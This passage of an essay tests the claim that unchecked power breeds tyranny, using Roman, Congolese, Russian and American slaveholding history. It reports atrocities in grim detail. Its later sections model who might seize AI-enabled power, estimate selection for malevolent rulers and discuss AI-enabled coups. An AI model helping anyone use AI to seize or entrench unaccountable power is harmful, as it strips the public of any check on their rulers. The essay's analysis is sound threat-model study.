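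Marcus Aurelius showed similar restraint when he had more reason to be afraid. In 175 Avidius Cassius, the governor of Syria, declared himself emperor. After Cassius's own officers killed him, Marcus refused to look at his severed head and spared most of his family. But his mercy went mainly to people of his own class. The senator and historian Cassius Dio reports that Marcus wanted to exterminate the Iazyges, a people who lived beyond the Danube. According to the Christian historian Eusebius, Marcus also ordered the execution of Christians in Lyon who wouldn't give up their faith.

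His son Commodus became sole emperor at eighteen. About two years later, in a plot organized by his sister, a man attacked him with a blade and announced that the senate had sent it. Commodus had senators killed throughout the rest of his reign. He also fought in the arena as a gladiator and renamed Rome after himself. On the last day of 192, his mistress, his chamberlain and the commander of his guard had an athlete strangle him.

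Fear explains some of this, since the killings became common after someone tried to kill Commodus. But Marcus faced a rebel with an army and didn't start a purge, and fear can't explain why Commodus wanted to name the capital after himself. Dio, who knew him, thought he was simple and easily led, but not naturally wicked. If Dio was right, power did make Commodus worse, through the people it brought around him. Antoninus held the same office for twice as long without becoming a tyrant, so near-absolute power doesn't turn everyone into one, at least within a couple of decades.

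The evidence for all three reigns comes largely from senators and people who shared their outlook, and they judged an emperor by how he treated senators. Dio had good reason to hate Commodus. He was in the stands when the emperor cut off an ostrich's head and waved it at the front rows, grinning, apparently to suggest that the senators might be next. In the *Historia Augusta*, a set of imperial biographies full of invented documents, Commodus at age twelve orders his servants to throw a bath attendant into a furnace because the water was lukewarm. Such stories were safe to tell once an emperor was dead, and his successors often benefited from them.

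Romans had more power over slaves in mines and on farms than over anyone else. Those slaves left no histories, and hardly any evidence survives to show whether their lives were better under Antoninus than under Commodus.

### Rulers who gave up power

Power does not always make people want more of it. The Roman dictator Sulla, the emperor Diocletian and King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan all gave it up willingly, though each had done great harm first.

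Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and made himself dictator with no fixed term, so he could have ruled for life. He began by posting lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The biographer Plutarch counts 520 names in the first few days, and some of those people were killed for their houses. Sulla barred their sons from public office, rewrote the constitution to strengthen the senate, and had given up all his offices by 79 BC. He spent his last year or so at his villa, writing his memoirs.

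Sulla used his dictatorship to take revenge and to establish a constitution he believed in, and once he had done both he was content to give up power. So a person can be a tyrant without any lasting love of power. Sulla's retirement was also very safe, because he had settled tens of thousands of his veterans on confiscated land in Italy and freed some 10,000 slaves who had belonged to his dead enemies. These freed slaves took his name and owed him their freedom.

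Diocletian abdicated in 305 after ruling for twenty years. When colleagues later asked him to come back, he supposedly replied that they wouldn't ask if they could see the cabbages he had grown. In his last two years in power, he had ordered the destruction of churches, the burning of scriptures and eventually death for Christians who refused to sacrifice to the gods. He may not have left entirely by choice. Lactantius, a Christian who hated him, claims that Diocletian was old and sick when his junior colleague Galerius bullied him into resigning. Lactantius also reports that a later emperor banished Diocletian's daughter and ignored his pleas to send her home.

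A ruler who steps down usually has to trust his successors, and Diocletian's family suffered at the hands of his. Sulla avoided this danger by keeping enough loyal supporters to form an army. A ruler with loyal machines could protect himself in the same way by giving up the government but keeping the machines, though he would then remain as unaccountable as he was in office.

Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan is one of the clearest cases in history of a ruler who accepted limits that nobody was forcing on him. He became king in 1972, at sixteen, with almost no legal limits on his authority. In 1998 he handed daily government to a council of ministers and gave the national assembly the power to remove him. He then had a constitution drafted and abdicated in favour of his son in 2006, and Bhutan held its first general election in 2008. He had no elections to win himself, and many of his subjects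 asked him not to introduce any.

During the same reign, his government drove out much of the country's Nepali-speaking minority. From 1988, census officials in the south asked people to prove that they had lived in Bhutan thirty years earlier. In 1989 the government required northern dress in public and stopped teaching Nepali in schools. After protests in 1990, soldiers and police arrested and tortured people, and officials made families sign forms saying that they were leaving voluntarily. By the mid-1990s about 100,000 people, roughly a sixth of the population, were living in refugee camps in Nepal. The government said that many were illegal immigrants.

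Fear probably played a part. India had absorbed neighbouring Sikkim in 1975, after people of Nepali descent had become a majority there, and Bhutan's leaders worried that the same would happen to them. Bhutan is also small and depends heavily on India, so the king was never free of outside constraints. But the dress code was meant to make everyone live by northern customs, and a secure ruler could want that too. The king seems to have wished his people well but to have had a narrow idea of who counted as his people. Bhutan has had elected governments since 2008, and they haven't taken the refugees back either.

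### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. He lobbied and put up buildings in Belgium, but under the constitution his orders took effect only if a minister signed them, and parliament controlled the money. In 1885 the European powers also recognised him as sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, which he never visited. It had no parliament or constitution, so he could make law there by decree.

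In the Congo, Leopold II began by claiming all "vacant" land, which meant nearly everything outside the villages and their fields, along with its ivory and wild rubber. People who had gathered rubber for themselves now had to deliver it to the state or to companies in which the state held shares. Officials set each village a quota, paid next to nothing for the rubber, and earned bonuses that rose with the amount they collected. If a village fell short, soldiers held the women hostage until the men came back from the forest with enough. Soldiers also flogged people with a whip of dried hippopotamus hide and burned villages that refused. Officers who suspected their men of wasting bullets on game demanded a severed hand for each cartridge used, and some soldiers made up the number by cutting hands off the living. Rubber exports rose from about 100 tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901.

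Nobody knows how many people died in the Congo Free State. Estimates run from around one million to fifteen million, and many writers repeat a figure of ten million. No one took anything close to a full census until the 1920s, so each estimate depends on a guess about the population in 1885. The higher figures come from the estimated fall in population, which includes deaths from sleeping sickness and smallpox as well as children who were never born because their parents were starving, in hiding or apart. Forced labour and flight made the epidemics worse, so the regime was partly responsible for those deaths too.

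cousin_it blamed the contrast between the two countries on the difference in power, but the timing of the terror suggests that Leopold's hunger for revenue mattered too. Leopold was just as unaccountable in the Congo in 1886 as in 1896. His officers were brutal from the start, seizing ivory and forcing men to carry loads, but the worst period began in the 1890s, after pneumatic tyres had pushed up the demand for rubber. On the other hand, he wanted money in Belgium too, and there he couldn't take it. So he needed both the desire for revenue and the absence of anyone who could stop him.

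A ruler who is accountable to one group may still do as he likes to another, as the neighbouring French Congo helps to show. France was a republic whose government answered to its voters, yet at the end of the 1890s it copied Leopold's system and gave companies control of huge territories, where their agents took hostages and used terror to get rubber. None of the people gathering the rubber could vote. In Leopold's case, too, the accountability that protected Belgians was their own hold over their king.

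Leopold kept demanding rubber from the Congo after he no longer needed the money. By 1890 the colony had used up much of his fortune, and he had to borrow 25 million francs from the Belgian state. A few years later rubber had made him enormously rich. He could have lowered the quotas then, but he kept them for another decade and spent the profits on monuments, palaces and property on the French Riviera. This is evidence against the view that plenty makes rulers kind, although kindness would have cost Leopold a lot of money.

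Leopold lost the Congo because he still depended on other people's opinions. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition, and concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. In 1904 the British government published a report by its consul, Roger Casement, who had travelled upriver and interviewed survivors. Missionaries showed photographs of mutilated children to audiences in Britain and America. Leopold appointed a commission to clear his name, but it confirmed most of the charges. In 1908, under pressure from Britain and the United States, Belgium's parliament took over the colony and set aside 50 million francs for Leopold, officially in gratitude for his sacrifices.

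The rubber terror then ended within a few years, but this doesn't prove that parliamentary control was the cause. Asian plantations were driving down the price of rubber during the same years, so those responsible for the terror were losing their profits as well as their impunity.

### Russian serf-owners

A person usually has to be exceptionally ambitious or well born to become an emperor or found a colony, but owning serfs or slaves required much less. Just before Russia abolished serfdom in 1861, about 100,000 nobles owned more than 20 million serfs. In the American South in 1860, nearly 400,000 people owned nearly four million slaves. Most owners had inherited or bought their serfs or slaves, and few had needed to defeat rivals in the kind of struggle that favours the ruthless. They were, however, richer than their neighbours and had grown up thinking that such ownership was natural.

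*Serfdom and State Power in Imperial Russia* (Bartlett, 2003) reports that by the middle of the eighteenth century, serfs had lost almost every legal right, though their owners weren't allowed to kill them. An owner could buy, sell and bequeath serfs, flog them, decide whom they married, hand them over to the army and, from 1760, send them to Siberia. When a German scholar living in St Petersburg in the 1760s urged his drunken manservant to work hard and make something of himself, the man replied, "I am a serf," and the scholar had no answer.

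Serfs' lives varied widely. Some owners had serfs trained as painters and musicians, and a few serfs grew rich in trade, holding property in their masters' names and even owning serfs of their own. Much depended on how the owner made his money. A serf who paid his dues in cash might work in a distant town and rarely see his master, while one who owed labour worked under close supervision on the estate. House servants fared worst, since they were always within reach of their master's temper. This suggests that owners exercised much of their everyday control to get work out of people, and that those who could collect money without such control often didn't bother with it.

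Bartlett also observes that landowners generally had no interest in ruining the peasants they lived off. This is Olson's argument about the stationary bandit, and it held for most owners most of the time. That incentive did not restrain Darya Saltykova, a noblewoman who at 25 inherited a large estate near Moscow from her husband. Between 1756 and 1762 she tortured and killed serfs, most of them women, even though every death reduced the value of her property.

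Serfs and their relatives repeatedly complained about Saltykova. Officials, many of whom knew her or her family, ignored the complaints or punished the people who made them. In 1762 relatives of the victims got a petition to the new empress, Catherine II, who wanted to show that the law applied to nobles too. After six years of investigation, officials had counted as many as 138 suspicious deaths, and the court held Saltykova responsible for 38. Catherine hesitated over the sentence because she needed the nobility's support. Saltykova stood chained on a platform in Moscow for an hour and spent the last 33 years of her life confined in a convent.

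Her case shows how much cruelty a person could get away with under a law that forbade it, but not how common such people were, since she is famous for being so extreme. There were others. When the reformer Mikhail Speranskii governed the province of Penza, he prosecuted a lady who had stabbed a serf boy to death with a penknife for not looking after her tame rabbit.

Official figures from the 1840s, reprinted in *Rebellion Of Peasants In Russia In 19th Century In The Volga Region*, give a rough idea of how many peasants died from cruel treatment by landlords and estate managers. They record 348 deaths from 1843 to 1847, between 40 and 89 a year. In the three years for which the figures include landlords among those held responsible, they list 67 landlords and 193 foremen, clerks and managers. A manager had to produce the income his employer expected, so some of the worst violence probably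 came from people who were themselves under pressure.

The true number of deaths was surely higher, because an owner could blame a death on fever. The count also leaves out everyone who survived a flogging. Still, the figures fit Herd's guess that fewer than one person in a hundred is sadistic towards people in general. One in a hundred serf-owners would have been about 1,000 people, and most of them could have been cruel without killing anyone or ending up in court.

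Owners were also in danger. *Rebellion Of Peasants In Russia In 19th Century In The Volga Region* reports that peasants killed 127 landlords and managers over the same five years. Serfs outnumbered landlords and managers by roughly a hundred to one, so, at least in the recorded cases, a landlord was more likely to be killed by his serfs than a serf was to be killed by a landlord. Owners who thought about this had a reason to hold back that an unconstrained ruler would lack.

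### Bennet Barrow's whip

Few slave owners recorded how often they hurt people. Bennet Barrow, a cotton planter in Louisiana, did so in his diary for 23 months in 1840 and 1841, and scholars have long disputed his figures.

The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used the diary in *Time on the Cross* (1974), which argued that slave-owners relied more on rewards than on pain. They calculated that each of Barrow's field hands was whipped 0.7 times a year on average. The historian Herbert Gutman answered in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* that someone on the plantation was whipped every four and a half days.

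Both figures come from the same 160 whippings. The average for each person is:

whippings per hand per year = whippings ÷ (number of hands × years)

Fogel and Engerman divided 160 whippings by 120 field hands and 1.92 years to get an average of 0.7 whippings per hand per year. But they took the figure of 120 from an inventory made when Barrow died in 1854, when he owned 200 people. The 1840 census lists only 129, according to a summary of the dispute from San José State University. If the same proportion worked in the fields, there were about 77 hands, and the average was about 1.1 whippings a year.

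Even the corrected average makes whipping sound rarer than it felt. According to Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a feature in an American history textbook, Barrow whipped 60 of his 77 field slaves at least once in the 23 months, and most of the other 17 were children or pregnant women. Whippings on plantations like his were public, and the other slaves had to watch. An adult who worked in Barrow's fields could therefore expect to be whipped before long and to see someone else whipped almost every week. Gutman's figure reflects the fear this caused better than the average per hand, which is the better measure of how much violence each person suffered directly.

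### Work, obedience and pleasure

Barrow usually wrote down why he had whipped someone. Nearly 80 per cent of his reasons concerned poor work, such as picking too little cotton or picking it with too much rubbish in it. When a man said he had gone blind and couldn't work, Barrow gave him 25 lashes and ordered him "to work Blind or not". The rest included quarrels, impudence, running away and breaking the curfew.

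So about four-fifths of the whippings had an economic purpose, at least in Barrow's mind. If machines had picked his cotton and he had kept whipping people for other reasons at the same rate, he would have whipped someone about every three weeks instead of every four and a half days. Even that may be too often, because people would have had less reason to run away if Barrow had no work for them and let them go.

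The economic share was probably smaller than it looks. Barrow alone judged what counted as poor work, so he could find some whenever he was angry. The whippings also don't seem to have improved anything, since he kept recording the same faults. Some of his other punishments went well beyond what a cotton crop required. He made men wear women's clothes and do the laundry, held people's heads under water and set dogs on them. At Christmas in 1839 he planned to display a runaway called Dennis on a scaffold in the middle of the slaves' quarters, wearing a red flannel cap. Humiliating Dennis may have deterred others from running away, but Barrow also seems to have enjoyed planning the spectacle.

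Barrow didn't think of himself as cruel. He called a neighbour who had castrated three slaves "the most cruel Master i ever knew of". He also gave his slaves dinners, dances and, in good years, money, including $700 at Christmas in 1840. In 1842 he wrote that times were too hard for presents, and in 1843 and 1844 he recorded no celebration. His generosity depended on how well he was doing, which somewhat supports the view that plenty makes people kinder. But he handed out the $700 in the middle of the 23 months in which he ordered 160 whippings, so we can infer little from his presents about how he behaved in the fields.

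One planter's diary doesn't show how others behaved, and historians don't know whether Barrow whipped more or less than most. Sutch (2018) offers wider evidence in *The Economics of African American Slavery*. He was one of the economists who tried to reproduce the results in *Time on the Cross* and found the book full of errors. He argues that planters were capitalists under constant pressure from competitors, and that the threat of the whip helped them stay in business.

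People with near-total power over others committed some of their worst acts without wishing to hurt anyone. In a sample of 5,785 slave sales in New Orleans between 1804 and 1862, only 40 kept a husband and wife together, and in 77 per cent the buyer took one person alone. Sellers believed they would get more money by selling people separately. Southern courts held that someone settling a dead owner's estate had a duty to split up families if that raised more money. A ruler who had no need to sell people would not have this financial reason to split up families.

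Sexual abuse is harder to explain by money, though children born to enslaved women did add to an owner's wealth. Fogel and Engerman denied that it was common, mainly because the census listed no slaves among Nashville's prostitutes. Sutch points out that the census didn't record slaves' occupations. By one estimate, census-takers in 1860 listed about 10 per cent of enslaved children under ten as mulatto. Some of these children had two parents of mixed descent, so the figure doesn't measure assaults, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that owners and overseers mostly left enslaved women alone. Machines that did all the work wouldn't remove the motive for sexual abuse, and an unconstrained ruler could act on it without risking scandal.

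Planters may also have valued being masters. Sutch cites research which found that southern factories earned two to three times the return of southern farms, yet only 6 per cent of planters invested in manufacturing. They may have been cautious, ignorant of industry, or satisfied with the rising price of the slaves they already owned. But planters who liked commanding people and displaying their obedience would also have stayed on the plantation, because slavery gave them more than the slaves' work.

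### People whose work was worth nothing

The closest parallel in these records to a ruler who no longer needs his subjects is an owner whose people were too old or ill to work. The price of a slave fell steeply in old age, so owners had little selfish reason to feed old slaves. Governments seem to have doubted that goodwill would be enough. A Russian law of 1734 ordered nobles to look after their serfs during famines, when the serfs could pay nothing, and several American states required owners to support slaves who could no longer work.

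Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1845 that when his grandmother became too old to be useful, her owners put up a hut for her in the woods and left her there to support herself. Three years later he published a letter to his former master, Thomas Auld, accusing him of having turned her out like an old horse. In 1849 he wrote again to withdraw the accusation, having heard that Auld had freed his other slaves, brought her into his own kitchen and was looking after her there. Auld may have done this out of kindness, but one of the best-known books in America had also portrayed him as a villain for several years. A ruler who controlled what people published would not face that kind of pressure.

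## Who would come to hold AI-enabled power

Most Russian serf-owners had inherited or bought their serfs, and the students in the money games became leaders by chance, so their conduct helps show how fairly ordinary people treat others in their power. But control of a powerful AI won't be assigned at random. If 99 people in 100 would rule decently, the hundredth could still end up ruling, because he wants power more than the others do and will do more to get it. Seth Herd guesses that fewer than one person in a hundred is sadistic, but the danger also depends on how much more common sadists are among people who gain power.

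### What a seizure of power reveals

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought compares a takeover by a person with a takeover by AI. For the human case, he considers what people who would seize power are like on average, since they may be very different from the average person. People vary greatly in how moral they are, and many would not overthrow a government even if they could, so we should expect someone who has done it to be less moral than a stranger. Davidson thinks this selection effect could be very strong.

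He adds a complication about AI that also applies to people. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how bound he feels to cooperate with others and respect the law, and only partly on his long-term goals. Someone who wants everyone to be happy and thinks the end justifies the means also has a reason to take over. So a seizure of power is strong evidence that the new ruler doesn't feel bound by rules, and weaker evidence that he wishes anyone harm. A ruler who wishes no harm may still be dangerous to his subjects, because respect for rules is one of the things that stop people from forcing their ideals on others.

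Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how large the effect could be:

malevolent share of those who seize power = *p* × *k* ÷ (*p* × *k* + 1 − *p*)

*p* is the malevolent share of the whole population, and *k* is how many times likelier a malevolent person is to seize power than anyone else. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are malevolent, and that one in 10,000 of the others would seize power. In a population of a million, 99 of the 990,000 people who are not malevolent would seize power. If *k* is 7, seven of the 10,000 malevolent people would too, making up about 7 per cent of the 106 who seize power. If *k* is 30, malevolent people would be 30 of 129, or about 23 per cent. They would make up half only if *k* were 99.

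A large *k* can build up from small advantages. If a person must pass five stages to reach the top, and malevolent people are twice as likely as others to pass each one, *k* is 2⁵, or 32. But a trait that helps at one stage may hurt at another. For example, someone who lies his way into a senior post may lose it when his colleagues compare what he told them.

These figures measure the risk of a malevolent ruler, not the risk of tyranny. The other 77 per cent could include greedy people, fanatics and people who don't care what happens to anyone else.

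### The personalities of autocrats

Althaus and Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that malevolent people often rise to power. By "malevolent" they mean very high in sadism or in at least one of the dark triad traits. Machiavellian people manipulate others and crave power or wealth, narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, and psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he had the film of their deaths shown repeatedly.

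Althaus and Baumann offer two reasons to expect such people to gain power. First, narcissism and Machiavellianism often come with an obsession with power, so people with these traits try harder to get it. Second, dictatorships tend to arise where politics is unstable and the law is weak, and these conditions put anyone reluctant to murder or betray at a serious disadvantage. They also think these traits are fairly stable over a lifetime. If so, Herd can't count on a malevolent ruler growing out of them.

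Althaus and Baumann draw their evidence mostly from famous cases, and they acknowledge that historians look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and may miss the same signs in leaders who did good. Torturing dissidents is also weaker evidence of an unusual character in a country where people expect rulers to do it. Autocracy does not always favour the worst candidates, either. Althaus and Baumann name Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius as leaders who seem to have had kinder personalities.

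In *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), Nai and Toros compared the personalities of 14 leaders they classed as having autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump, with those of 143 other candidates. The ratings covered the main candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. After each election, about six specialists in the country's politics rated each candidate on short descriptions, such as "tends to be callous or insensitive". All 14 leaders were on the political right, so Nai and Toros also compared them separately with other right-wing candidates.

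| Average rating, from 0 to 4 | The 14 autocrats | All 143 others | Right-wing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

Nai and Toros put the gap in psychopathy at 0.67 of a standard deviation, but they seem to have used a formula meant for groups of equal size. Their groups had 14 and 143 members, and with those sizes their figures imply a gap of slightly more than one standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of one standard deviation would put about 9 per cent of the autocrats above a level that only 1 per cent of the others exceed, which corresponds to a *k* of about 10.

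This probably overstates the difference in character. The experts had watched these leaders threaten opponents and attack the press, and anyone who sees a politician do that is likely to call him callous. The ratings may therefore partly describe the autocratic behaviour they are supposed to explain. The experts also leaned slightly to the left. On the other hand, the comparison group was made up of politicians, who may themselves be unusual. The 157 candidates scored highest on average for narcissism, and Emmanuel Macron was among those who scored above 3.5.

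### Bosses and civil servants

Researchers can study far more company managers than dictators. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The link held for men but hardly at all for women. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. A weak link would make little difference even at the extremes. If leaders scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher than other people on average, about 1.7 per cent of them would score as high as the top 1 per cent of other people.

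Psychopathy, as these researchers measure it, combines boldness, impulsiveness and meanness. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that boldness helps leaders make hard decisions when other people are afraid. So the weak link between psychopathy and leadership may come partly from boldness, which doesn't make anyone a tyrant. But the average could also hide a more dangerous group. Impulsive people get into trouble, and Althaus and Baumann think the worst danger comes from people who are cruel and manipulative but have good self-control. Such people have reason to lie on questionnaires and charm the colleagues who rate them.

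Another way to study selection is to ask who wants a public post. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had 669 final-year students in Bangalore each roll a die 42 times and report the results, with more money for higher numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular report was a lie, but they could identify implausible totals. About 34 per cent of the students reported totals that only 1 per cent of honest people would reach. Students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. Students who behaved less generously in another task were also more likely to want one. To check whether the dice results reflected behaviour at work, Hanna and Wang gave the dice task to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had recorded through random checks in an earlier experiment. Nurses with above-average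 totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

The pattern was reversed in Denmark. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service in Denmark*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015) asked 862 students of law, economics and political science to guess a series of dice rolls. The students saw each roll before reporting their guess, so they could claim to be right every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated about 10 percentage points less than the others.

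The difference probably arises because dishonest people go where they can make the most money. An Indian official has more chances to take bribes or skip work. Corruption is rare in Denmark and private firms pay better, so Danes who care most about money tend to prefer careers such as finance. When Barfort and colleagues asked the students which job they would choose if the public sector paid more, those who chose the public sector were more dishonest on average than those who chose it at current pay.

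If this holds for higher positions, who seeks power depends on what it offers. Control of the most advanced AI would bring enormous wealth, and an unconstrained ruler could never go to prison for taking it, so the position would resemble the Indian civil service far more than the Danish one. But wanting a comfortable government job is very different from wanting to rule a country, and a student who lies about dice to earn a few dollars may have no wish to hurt anyone. These experiments give more reason to expect greedy rulers than cruel ones, and Herd expects abundance to satisfy greed.

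### Seizing power by force or fraud

The route to power also affects how strongly selection favours malevolent people. Someone who seizes a state has to break the law, deceive colleagues and accept that people may die. For most of history, they also had to win over officers, outwit rivals and frighten anyone who hesitated, which favoured people good at dominating others.

A seizure of power with AI might reward different abilities. If machines do the fighting and the administration, the winner may be whoever saw early what the technology could do, grasped the stakes and controlled the computers. None of that requires unusual cruelty or charm, so a shy engineer with excellent foresight might beat a general practiced at intimidating people.

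One way to weigh this argument is to split *k* in two:

*k* = advantage in getting the opportunity × greater willingness to take it

Suppose that in an ordinary coup malevolent people are six times as likely as others to get into a position to seize power, and five times as likely to go ahead once there. Then *k* is 30, and malevolent people make up about 23 per cent of those who succeed. If AI removes their advantage in opportunity but doesn't change their willingness, *k* falls to 5 and their share to about 5 per cent. So the argument could make a large difference, but it applies only to opportunity. Technical foresight may put someone in a position to take over a country, but most engineers in that position would still have to overcome their conscience.

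Ruthless people can also have foresight. Putin's profile resembled that of other autocrats in several ways, but the experts rated him relatively high on strategic planning, according to the University of Amsterdam (2020). A malevolent person who plans well and controls his temper would do well in either kind of seizure of power.

An AI-enabled coup would also require fewer accomplices. This reduces the need for bullying, but it removes people who might have refused to back a malevolent leader. It is unclear how much protection we would lose, because people have often misjudged such leaders. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill, who said that poor Chamberlain had wrongly believed he could trust Hitler, and added, "But I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin".

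Dictators have also needed followers, which gave them a reason to treat at least some people decently. On LessWrong, one commenter on Davidson's essay argued that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed it, and might have killed nearly everyone on Earth if he could have replaced them with whatever he preferred. Another replied that most non-physical human desires involve other people, so a ruler would want some around. But that ruler may want them to cower. The first commenter also expected AI companions to be funnier, kinder and better company than humans, so even a sociable ruler might not keep many people.

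### Winning an election first

A leader can also win office legally and then remove the courts, journalists and rivals who could stop him. All 14 autocrats studied by Nai and Toros came to power through elections. Unlike victims of a coup, voters can reject a candidate who seems cruel, but they don't always want to. Nai and Toros cite earlier work by Nai in which candidates who scored higher on psychopathy tended to attract more votes. Conscientious candidates did too, so voters seem to reward both toughness and discipline, the combination Althaus and Baumann fear most.

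Politicians' character varies from place to place. In a Danish study that Nai and Toros mention, politicians scored higher than voters on a measure of honesty and humility. The politicians may have rated themselves too favorably, but the result fits what Barfort and colleagues found among Danish students.

Most elected leaders leave office when their term ends, so those who remove the checks on their power are an unusual group even among election winners. Some may love power for its own sake, while others may fear prison or believe that their opponents will ruin the country. Leaders who acted out of fear are the most likely to become milder once they are safe. A leader who removed the courts because they blocked his plans for the country will probably carry out those plans.

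### Inheriting a leading AI company

Someone might come to hold this power without scheming for it. The founder of a leading AI company might die and leave control to a daughter or a deputy, and a few years later the company's systems might become strong enough to run a country. The heir's character would be closer to an ordinary person's than a schemer's would be, as was true of most serf-owners, though the heir would probably be richer and more used to getting their way. An ordinary character would not guarantee good rule, and the Roman emperor Commodus, who also inherited his position, ruled badly.

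Inheritance still involves some selection, because the heir can refuse. Suppose that half of decent heirs would hand control to some public body, but only one in twenty malevolent heirs would. Then a malevolent heir is 1.9 times as likely as a decent one to keep the power, and about 2 per cent of those who keep it are malevolent. The effect is far smaller than in the examples of seizure.

A chief executive who has fought for the job for twenty years is a different case. The weak link that Landay and colleagues found is the best available evidence about such people, but it comes from leaders in general. Hardly any of those leaders had the chance to run something as valuable as a leading AI company, and a more valuable position may attract more people who want it for the wrong reasons.

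### Taking power to forestall someone worse

A person might also take power reluctantly because he believes someone worse is about to, like Dr Reeves in Davidson and colleagues' story. This route favours people who are confident in their own judgement. It gives sadists no special advantage, although a sadist could also claim to be saving the world.

Even if everyone involved means well, the person who acts may be the one who has made a mistake. Suppose 30 well-meaning people could each take over, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that only he can prevent a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. The resulting ruler would be well-meaning but unusually sure of himself, or unusually suspicious of his rivals. He is more likely to impose his ideals than to be cruel. He might also plan to give the power back when the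 danger is over, but hold on to it because he keeps seeing new dangers.

People who run AI companies have worried for years about who would hold the power that AI brings. In July 2026, Elon Musk said he had backed the creation of OpenAI to offset Google's near-total dominance of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He thought the effort might have backfired and sped up the AI race.

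OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly to stop any one person from controlling AI. By 2017, two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were warning a third, Elon Musk, that he could become a dictator. Their email agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create a dictatorship with AI. But they wrote that although Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AI, he had shown in negotiations that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. They were also unsure what Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wanted, and asked him why that title was so important to him and whether AI was really his main motivation.

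The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a witness for Musk paid $5,000 an hour, testified that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). He said whichever company first built AI that surpassed humans at many tasks would have a very big and growing advantage. Anyone who believes this has the same reason as the rivals he fears to build such AI first, even if his intentions are good.

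Witnesses also questioned whether Musk and Altman could be trusted. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. OpenAI argued that Musk was suing mainly to damage a competitor to his own AI company. Both sides had strong reasons to make the other look bad, so the testimony is weak evidence about either man's character. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal. The jurors were not asked to decide which man would be safer with power that no court could take away.

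## How much the argument must assume about motives

Nobody knows who will end up controlling the most powerful AI, so the constraint-removal argument needs a general claim about unconstrained rulers rather than a claim about one person's character. People who make the argument could mean any of four such claims, and each supports a different conclusion.

| What the argument assumes | What follows if AI ends rulers' dependence |
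|---|---|
| Every unconstrained ruler would tyrannise | Tyranny is certain |
| Most would | Tyranny is likely under any given ruler |
| Enough would that the risk is unacceptable when nobody could undo the result | People should prevent such a ruler from arising |
| None need to, because unchecked power is itself the wrong | Even a kind ruler would wrong his subjects |

Only the claim about every ruler makes tyranny certain. Glaucon made such a claim when he said a just man with the ring would act like an unjust one. A single exception would refute it, and people differ so much that exceptions seem very likely. Even the Athenian in Plato's *Laws* allowed for one, and more than a third of the leaders in Giurge and colleagues' experiment gave up money to help their followers.

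Acton's remark that great men are almost always bad men is closer to the claim that most unconstrained rulers would choose tyranny. One kind emperor can't refute that claim, because it is about proportions, and nobody has a sample of unconstrained rulers to count. But people can want to stop an unconstrained ruler from arising without believing the claim. Nearly everyone would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely.

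### How small risks add up

The claim about unacceptable risk combines a probability with a judgement about how much risk people should accept. A simple formula gives the probability:

chance of at least one tyrant = 1 − [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

Here *p* is the chance that a ruler starts out bad, *c* is the chance that a decent ruler turns bad, and *n* is the number of rulers. To stay decent, a ruler has to start decent and then not turn, so the formula multiplies 1 − *p* by 1 − *c*. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent. One ruler then has an 85.5 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.90) of staying decent and a 14.5 per cent chance of becoming a tyrant. The chance that five rulers in a row all stay decent is 0.855⁵, or 46 per cent, so the chance of at least one tyrant is 54 per cent.

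In this example, a large majority of rulers would govern decently, yet at least one in five successive rulers would more likely than not be a tyrant. The figures are only illustrative. In the earlier examples using Bayes' rule, malevolent people alone made up between 5 and 23 per cent of those who seized power, and *p* should also include greedy rulers and fanatics. Someone much more optimistic might put both *p* and *c* at 1 per cent. The chance of a tyrant would then be 2 per cent for one ruler and just under 10 per cent for five.

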